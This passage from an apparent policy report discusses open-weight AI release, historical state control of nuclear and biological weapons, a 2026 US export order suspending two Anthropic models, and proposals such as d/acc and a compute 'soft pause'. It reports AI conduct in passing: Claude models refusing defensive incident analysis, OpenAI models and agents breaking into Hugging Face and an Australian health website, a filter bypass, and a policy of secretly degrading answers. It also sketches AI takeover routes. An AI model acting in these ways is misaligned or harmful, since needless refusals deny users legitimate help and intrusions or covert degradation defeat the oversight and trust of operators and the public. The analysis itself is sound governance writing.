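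Google and OpenAI, which also depend on closed models, signed the letter against restrictions after first staying out. But signing did not oblige OpenAI to publish its best models, and Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, has warned that "full AI communism" could follow if open-weight models came to dominate, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

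In early August the Trump administration decided that its voluntary review of new models would cover only closed ones, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Officials were still considering whether to include open ones, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. For now, the government reviews models that their developers could still withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can withdraw after release. The practical reason is that a voluntary scheme depends on companies that want Washington's goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that," a source says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

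### Openness and the race

When Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* appeared in 2017, openness in AI mostly meant publishing algorithms and source code. He expected more openness to benefit the world in the short term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He was less sure how it would affect progress in the medium term. Companies might invest less in ideas that rivals could copy, but some would give one product away to sell another. Nvidia, for example, would gain from free models that need its chips.

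The long-term effects worried him more. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks. A leader that has built a superintelligent system might need another six months to make it controllable, or might be able to make it safe only by slowing it down a hundredfold. It could accept either if its lead were large, but with many rivals close behind, it might lose that lead to someone less careful. This is the danger in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, and openness increases it by bringing the competitors closer together.

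Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise AI, and it lets outsiders check a developer's work on safety. Developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on it. But he doubted that many AI systems would keep one another under control. Developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw, and systems that restrain each other may still not serve people. He pointed out that having many competing humans did little for the other hominid species. On balance, he thought closer competition would probably increase existential risk, though he called his conclusions tentative. He favoured openness about safety methods, goals and governance, which does not require a developer to publish a model.

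Weights differ from the algorithms Bostrom had in mind because they give a rival a finished model to build on, but not the full method for making a better one. The effect on the race also depends on who publishes. If the leader published its weights, it would lose most of its advantage. But most open models now come from companies behind the leader and mainly help others who are also behind.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.AI, one of the two organisations that produced the framework, publishes open-weight models. The omission is reasonable as far as the behaviour of a single model goes, but Bostrom is concerned with what developers do when rivals are close, and tests of a model cannot measure that.

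### Attack and defence

A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Defenders have a large advantage because one fix can go out to millions of computers at almost no cost, but they need models that will do the work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's investigators first turned to two Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, then helped the investigators reconstruct the intrusion, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). The developer of a closed model could lift its safeguards for defenders it trusts, but they would need its permission during an emergency.

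Defenders can prepare if they get a capability before attackers do. In the UK institute's tests of hacking ability, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

Suppose that defenders with early access to a closed model secure a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. If an open model catches up after ten months, 11% of the systems are still exposed, compared with 21% after seven months and 41% after four. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few months matter and why faster patching could make the same release much safer.

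Kimi K3 was less dangerous than its debut suggested. Four days before its weights came out, the British institute and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is stronger evidence of danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to a bank.

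In biology, the defender's advantage largely disappears because human bodies can't be patched like software. A new vaccine must be tested, manufactured and delivered, which Amodei expects to take years even in the best case. If a defence takes two years, a lead of seven or ten months is of little use. A cheap way to engineer a deadly virus could be one of Bostrom's black balls, and the chance that someone uses it rises as more independent actors acquire it.

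It is less clear whether AI already makes this easy. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect for those models, but it is compatible with AI having more than doubled the chance of success or not having helped at all.

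*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The two results are consistent if AI gives novices knowledge more easily than hands-on skill. Neither study shows how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has that skill. Both used models from mid-2025, so they cannot show that the best models of late 2026 are safe to release openly.

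### Compared with what?

Many researchers judge an open release by its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as how much the release adds to the danger society already faces from existing models and other technologies. If a textbook already explains how to do something dangerous, a model that repeats the explanation adds little risk. The test is fair to open developers because it excludes dangers that would exist without their model.

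The marginal risk of releasing a model openly depends on which existing models it is compared with. Before OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tested its practical knowledge of dangerous biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026). The release therefore added little to what other open models could already do. But the best models on the test, open and closed, were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Each new model could have passed a test of marginal risk while models as a whole approached expert level.

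The report warns that small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over the previous level, the total would rise by 63%. A marginal test, which judges each release by the risk it adds, also lets the least careful developer set the standard, since others can point to that developer's model and say that theirs adds no risk. The test works better with a fixed limit on total risk, and it should be strictest for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold.

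A closed model's safeguards count in this comparison only if they work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Publishing those models' weights would have removed a barrier that was already low. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear how well safeguards for open models work and how much extra risk these models pose. Stronger safeguards on closed models would widen the difference between open and closed release.

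### Between open and closed

Several proposals would make access depend on what a model can do. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) suggest that most models stay open. Developers would let only vetted researchers download models above a danger threshold, much as medical databases restrict access to patients' records. Other researchers could experiment in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release. Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to use more cautious thresholds than developers of closed ones, because developers cannot add protections to an open model after releasing it.

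Restricting downloads to vetted institutions is riskier than it sounds. If fifty institutions hold copies of a model and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of a leak in the first year is about 40%, and one leak amounts to an open release. Downloads therefore suit models that would do limited harm if leaked. Researchers would have to use the most dangerous models on computers run by the developer or a public body.

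Thresholds also need a common standard. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but there was no shared test to compare them. Without such a test, and without China's participation, withholding an American model might delay the spread of its abilities by only a few months. That could be long enough to fix many software security flaws but would help little against a new biological virus.

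Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Perplexity, one of the letter's first signatories, is more worried about who controls access. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons and rejects "openness at all costs". But he objects to a handful of companies now deciding who may do research at the frontier. He cites a policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed it had the right to decide.

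He proposes a research commons, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give independent scientists frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Like Popper, he thinks safety comes from finding and correcting errors. He hopes the commons would explore methods that the largest companies overlook, though he doesn't expect it to match their budgets.

The commons could let outsiders examine dangerous models without giving them to everyone. But Konwinski wants the commons to compete "in the open", and he does not say which of its models it should withhold. Publishing them all would mean running the same irreversible risks that Moonshot runs. If it withheld the most dangerous ones, its managers would become gatekeepers too, though perhaps with less commercial reason to abuse the position.

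### Which grounds for openness remain

If developers withheld only the most dangerous models, most of the everyday benefits of openness would remain. Hospitals could still keep their records on their own systems, speakers of neglected languages could adapt models to their needs, and businesses could switch suppliers. Few of these uses need the best model. Free models a few months behind the frontier would also keep competing with closed ones, which would limit what companies could charge.

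The need for outside inspection is a weaker reason to release a model openly if vetted outsiders could examine it without a release. It is still a reason, because whoever did the vetting might exclude troublesome critics. Giving several independent bodies a legal right of access would reduce that danger.

A tiered system would do least to address the argument from power. People who fear that a small group will dominate everyone else are worried about exclusive control of the best models, and those are the ones the system would withhold. Scott thinks the two letters of July 2026 together point towards such a two-tier arrangement. But publishing the weights would spread power less widely than it seems to. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), so only an organisation with a great deal of hardware can run it at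 full size. Publication therefore mainly gives power to other companies and to states. Having several independent developers, each subject to outside inspection, would prevent a monopoly without also giving the most capable models to anyone who can rent a data centre.

That compromise may become harder to sustain. If the threshold is a fixed level of danger, a growing share of new models will cross it as AI improves, and the models available to the public will fall further behind those that developers keep private. Better defences would let governments raise the threshold, and removing dangerous biology from training data might let developers release models that are highly capable at everything else. Without either change, a rule that now withholds a few models could end up withholding almost every frontier model.

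## How have governments used control over dangerous technology?

If a rule withheld almost every frontier model, governments would decide who could use them. Advocates of consolidation tend to assume that a state would use this power carefully and could make others careful too, while critics tend to assume that it would hide its mistakes and keep its powers. The history of nuclear energy and biological weapons offers evidence for both views, and in June 2026 the United States added the first case involving AI.

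### A plan to own the atom

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government wanted to know whether international control was possible. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential member. The group decided that letting each country run its own nuclear plants under international inspection would not be safe enough. A plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what its owners intended.

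The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to produce bomb material. Countries could do harmless work, such as medical research, under licence. Cheating would be easy to recognise, because any national plant of the dangerous kind would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

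The financier Bernard Baruch presented an American version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, with controls to follow and the veto left intact. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

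Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's timetable required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had a monopoly. The United States would have had to disarm first under the Soviet timetable, with no way to check whether anyone else was arming. Better terms might have failed too, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and his scientists tested a bomb in August 1949. Nobody tried international ownership, so we don't know whether it would have worked. But the negotiations show how hard it is to reach agreement when one country has a lead and another expects to catch up, which is roughly the position of the United States and China in AI.

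### Monopoly and secrecy at home

While the diplomats argued, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all bomb material and of nearly all the plants that could make it. It also made information about weapons and their materials secret from the moment anyone thought of it until the commission chose to release it.

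The US government's monopoly on nuclear weapons kept bombs out of private hands, and no thief or terrorist has ever set one off. It did not limit the government's own stockpile, which grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to about 31,000 in 1967. Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, because spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had already passed on the design. It did shut out Britain, America's partner in the wartime project, which went on to test its own bomb in 1952.

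Secrecy also protected officials from embarrassment. In April 1947 a commission memorandum ordered staff to classify documents about experiments on human beings if they might upset public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The public learned the full story only in the 1990s, when a presidential advisory committee investigated. The commission also had to promote nuclear power while judging whether it was safe, a conflict of interest that Congress ended only in 1974. All this happened in a democracy with a free press and independent courts. A government that owned the only AI project would also have to promote the technology while judging its safety, and could classify embarrassing test results in the same way.

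### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had worked on the wartime bomb, thought that secrecy between countries was dangerous. In 1944 he warned Roosevelt and Churchill of an arms race, and they responded by ordering inquiries into his activities. In an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, he argued that countries would not trust any system of control unless they had full access to one another's laboratories and industries. He therefore wanted governments to make an open world their first aim. He saw "openness as the way to overcome the present crisis" because, he wrote, knowledge was the basis of civilisation.

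Bohr wanted rivals to see enough of one another's work to check whether their fears were justified. He did not propose letting anyone make a bomb. Governments could do the equivalent for AI by admitting foreign inspectors to data centres and sharing the results of safety tests, without publishing any model's weights. His argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a secret national project than to a joint project that outsiders can inspect, and it gives little support to open release.

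Niels Bohr had no good answer to a government that refused openness. He hoped that people everywhere would demand an open world, but Soviet citizens had no safe way to demand anything, and the Korean War began sixteen days after the date on his letter. Governments later accepted a limited version of his idea. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, each let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile factories. By then, both wanted the agreement for other reasons, so openness may have made their trust last without creating it.

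### What the non-proliferation treaty achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's governments promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament.

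The treaty relies on inspecting national plants without owning them, a method that Lilienthal's group thought inadequate. Its record is better than the group expected, though Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the inspected sites, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 war. North Korea used the treaty's exit clause in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. It is also hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves, because countries had other reasons not to build bombs. Bombs were expensive, and some countries, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection.

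The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence that governments can slow the spread of a dangerous technology for decades while remaining independent of one another. It is weaker evidence that they can do so fairly. The treaty commits the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, but they still have their weapons more than half a century after it took effect. A country asked to give up advanced AI in return for a promise that those who have it will share it later therefore has good reason to ask for firmer terms.

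### A violation inside a treaty

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons, and signed it in 1972. Soon afterwards it secretly created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that did military research on anthrax, smallpox and plague. At its height the programme, including the military's own laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. The convention did not provide for inspections, which might have found the laboratories.

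In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists preserved evidence by hiding tissue samples. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who investigated the outbreak, at first found the official story plausible. President Yeltsin admitted a military cause in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been, and in 1994 they showed that most had been in a narrow band downwind of the laboratory.

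The case shows that state control does not by itself make dangerous research careful or honest. The state caused the accident, concealed it from the doctors treating its victims, and broke a treaty it had helped to write. But the Soviet Union was a dictatorship in which no newspaper or court could have exposed the programme, and the case does not show that private laboratories would have been safer. It bears most directly on agreements to halt AI development, because a government could sign one and continue in secret if nobody had the right to inspect its work.

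### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, so that they could find flaws in their own software. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

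The speed shows that a government can withdraw a dangerous model without owning the company that makes it or reducing the number of companies, provided the model runs on computers that the company or its partners control. This counters one argument for consolidation. But the order only restricted the use of two finished models, and Anthropic could go on training the next one, so the case is not evidence that a government can slow AI development.

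The government gave few reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, though officials had described one verbally, a way of getting past Fable 5's filters. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. The letter became public four days later, when Bloomberg obtained it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but didn't explain why that rule justified excluding every foreigner.

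Officials and the company disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get a working cyberweapon out of the model, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the order ended, identifies the source as a report by Amazon researchers. It adds that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the report's one attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can repeat its test, which makes it better evidence than a letter without details.

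Outsiders also cannot tell whether the order was purely a safety precaution or partly a punishment, because the government could issue it without published criteria. In February, the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. Two weeks after it was issued, however, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, which suggests a broader worry, although this was a request rather than an order. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

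Independent review came late or not at all. Export licence applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy Departments as well as Commerce. S&amp;P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that this order had not gone through such a review and did not need to. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The order's legal basis was also untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told companies in three published opinions that remote access to software is not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

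The order ended through negotiation. On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company promised to cooperate with the government on future models and to report malicious use, and that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The temporary order therefore left Anthropic with lasting obligations that no legislature had voted on.

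These events give some support to people who trust democratic governments. Within five weeks, a newspaper had obtained the letter, a customer had sued, the government had reversed itself and an official had answered questions in Congress. The truth about Sverdlovsk took thirteen years to come out. But this was a fairly easy test of democratic checks, because the company was rich, could speak freely and had millions of annoyed customers, and the government could not yet use superintelligence to ignore them.

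Foreigners had much less protection. According to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, the British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had agreed terms for access to Mythos 5 only days earlier, and that more than 100 American and allied security experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions. Even the US National Security Agency's teams for simulating attacks reportedly lost access to Mythos under the order, according to Defense One (2026).

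None of these reports measures the damage, and the interruption was short, but the political effect may last longer. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that Europe must build its own frontier models, as Britain built its own atomic bomb after 1946. If other governments follow that advice, an order meant to limit how many actors have a dangerous capability will have increased the number of projects to build it. The German Marshall Fund also mentions reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, so foreign customers have a supplier that American export controls cannot reach.

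### Promises and private requests

Three months after the government shut down a product without a specific law, it left the leading companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several of these companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company agreed to introduce internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of its board read the results. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the text acknowledges that its steps might later become law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

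Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its commitment. As a recent example of why this matters, he notes that OpenAI learned in August that one of its AI agents had broken into a website of Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Together, the June order and the commitment suggest that a government can be too forceful and too lenient within the same few months. Neither people who expect the state to protect the public carefully nor people who expect it to take control whenever it can would have predicted both.

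In December, the New York Times reported a more secretive kind of control. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to a summary of the report, any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the administration requested a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The agency disputes the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

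The danger behind the reported request was real. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Keeping the details secret while banks and hospitals change their systems is sensible. On 2 December the government publicly urged everyone to switch to newer methods without these weaknesses.

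But an agency that breaks codes has a reason to leave some software flaws unrepaired. The agency reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Hackers stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017. About a month later, others used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. VandeHei writes that the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He considers this smart, proactive work, and he may be right, but outsiders cannot check because they don't know which models the administration stopped or why.

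### Uranium and software

On the day the June order ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The comparison is a poor guide to how well state control of AI would work, though it makes such control look natural because almost nobody wants a private market in nuclear weapons.

Stolen uranium is easier to detect than stolen model weights, because inspectors can weigh uranium and count fuel rods, whereas copying weights leaves the original in place. A stolen model can also run on many computers at once, while a bomb is destroyed when it is used. In 1946 the American government already owned the whole bomb industry, but today it would have to take AI from companies with hundreds of millions of customers, and nationalisation is already contentious.

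The most important difference is that the Acheson–Lilienthal plan depended on a line between safe and dangerous work, whereas the same request to an AI can be either. According to Anthropic, the technique that led to the June order was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders do this every day, and an attacker who wants to exploit the flaws would begin the same way.

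Training an AI model is closer to the nuclear case than using one is, because governments can monitor chip factories and large data centres. A finished model is more like encryption software, which the United States tried to stop people from exporting in the 1990s by classing it as a munition. People spread the programs online anyway, and supporters of one program printed its code in a book, which they could legally export. The government dropped most of the controls around the end of the decade.

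In *Locked Down*, Leicht doubts that AI would escape control so easily. Developing it depends on expensive infrastructure and the government's goodwill, and a state that controlled the best AI could use it to monitor chips and detect anyone else catching up. His argument is good for frontier models but weaker for those some months behind, because the computing power needed to match them keeps falling and nobody can recall published weights. Control over training might therefore slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, as control over uranium has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the delay would be shorter unless governments also monitored much smaller computers.

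### Dividing the power to restrict

Leicht expects governments to tighten their control of AI even if critics object, because the security risks are real and officials will not accept answers such as "there probably won't be many jailbreaks". He would tolerate much more misuse in exchange for wider access, but thinks that position cannot win. He therefore asks how security measures could distribute power as well as concentrate it, and proposes dividing power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside parties.

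He thinks civilian agencies matter because once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make the decisions, and nobody else can show that they are wrong. He wants Congress to pass even a modest law soon, since laws written during a crisis tend to give the president more power, as the Patriot Act did after the attacks of September 2001. He also wants protection for whistleblowers and a body that investigates AI accidents without regulating the industry, like the American board that investigates plane crashes.

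Leicht's most original suggestion is that independent organisations become better than the NSA at testing models, so that the government can no longer claim that only its secret agencies have the skill. Two independent evaluators, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. His suggestion would work only while companies or the law gave evaluators access to models, and he concedes that none of his measures would stop a government determined to override them. He is counting on the many officials who would rather not judge every new AI risk themselves.

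The June order suggests that spreading expertise across several bodies does not by itself divide the power to decide. Commerce is a civilian department, outside researchers found the flaw, and a civilian testing centre examined the filters before and after the repair. But one department held the power to decide, and it did not have to persuade anyone else before it acted or in the eighteen days that followed. The court and Congress might have demanded reasons, but they take months to act. A check on this kind of power has to operate within days to make any difference. For secret requests like those reported in December, someone outside the agency also has to know that the request exists.

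## Can the same safety be had with less concentration?

Governments could set up such checks before the next emergency instead of improvising during it. Several people go further and propose whole systems that would provide much of the safety of a single government project without putting so much power in one place. Their proposals range from better air filters to a worldwide halt on AI training, and they differ most in who could stop whom.

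### Making attack harder

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, makes the proposal that needs the least central power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that work without giving a central authority more power. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin thinks the two aims support each other, because easier defence lets many independent groups coexist and makes it less likely that somebody will take permanent power by offering protection.

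He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the new virus in a single breath, buildings filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends within two months because 60% of people wear masks when their device finds the virus and stay at home when they test positive. The arithmetic is plausible. If each infected person would otherwise infect five others, and filters cut that to two, then preventing 60% of infected people from infecting anyone cuts it to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. With either measure alone, each infected person would still infect two others on average, and the outbreak would grow.

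D/acc mainly addresses misuse, but Buterin also applies it to loss of control. An AI that tried to take over might hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and secure software, clean air and better ways of checking claims would make this harder. These defences need funding, and Buterin wants to avoid having a central planner decide which projects get it. In one scheme he is developing, human jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to some result, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of other projects.

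The main weakness of d/acc is that defences take time to build. Buterin says the most compelling criticism he received came from people who expected AGI within about three years and superintelligence three years later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may always be cheaper than any defence. AI may also be able to attack systems before anyone has secured them, even where defenders would eventually win.

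### A pause button that nobody owns

Buterin therefore proposes two temporary measures. The milder one is legal liability for users, companies that develop or provide AI, and owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe. Under the rule for equipment owners, Hugging Face might have owed damages if OpenAI's escaped models had used its servers to do catastrophic harm. That would be harsh on a victim of hacking, but it would give all server owners a strong reason to secure their servers.

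Liability works poorly for the largest risks because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $500 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $10 billion. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Buterin also concedes that liability would not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

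His stronger measure is a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, could carry a chip that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work on every device, so nobody could authorise one data centre without authorising them all.

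This all-or-nothing feature is the best part of the design. An authority that can stop companies one at a time can also exempt its army or its friends, who then gain a monopoly while everyone else waits. Under Buterin's scheme, the three bodies could stop only everyone or no one, which avoids the one-sidedness that the Soviet Union objected to in the Baruch Plan.

Requiring three signatures makes AI computing easy to stop and hard to continue. If AI became dangerous and each body independently had a 20% chance of wrongly signing, there would be only a 0.8% chance that all three signed. But if each had a 5% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, such as a political quarrel, the world would lose most of its AI computing power about one year in seven. Hospitals that relied on large data centres would lose their AI when the laboratories did, so the bodies would be under heavy pressure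 to keep signing.

The soft pause also needs inspectors, because a chipmaker could secretly leave out the lock. The pause would not affect chips people already own, and its effect would fade. Buterin expects that whatever needs a supercomputer at one time will probably run on a laptop five years later.

In a later essay, "Balance of Power", which appeared in translation as *Vitalik* (Buterin, 2026), Buterin considers how large organisations extend a lead. An organisation with twice another's resources may make slightly more than twice as much progress, so that a year later it has 2.02 times the other's resources. At that rate, the ratio would take about seventy years to double, but an intelligence explosion could shorten that to months.

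Ideas used to spread when employees changed jobs or competitors took products apart. Automation reduces the number of employees who could carry ideas away, and companies can now sell access to software that customers cannot inspect. Buterin wants governments to force technology to spread, for example by banning contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, or by taxing products according to how proprietary they are. These policies would require a state strong enough to overrule the largest companies. They would also narrow the gap between rivals, which increases racing in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and spread methods that help attackers. Buterin relies on d/acc to make this safe, so his plan works only if the defences are ready in time.

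### Common limits for many builders

The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on and after 28 July 2026 want to be able to slow every leading developer at once. Willison (2026) puts their number at 1,324, and Nolan reports that they include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their statement says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to help develop them. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

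Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories believe competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. In June, Anthropic had said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). This reasoning resembles Carlsmith's example of two governments that would each wait if they could trust the other to do so. Common limits would provide that trust while leaving the companies separate.

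On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a form for such limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive limit. They would limit even a perfectly aligned AI, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

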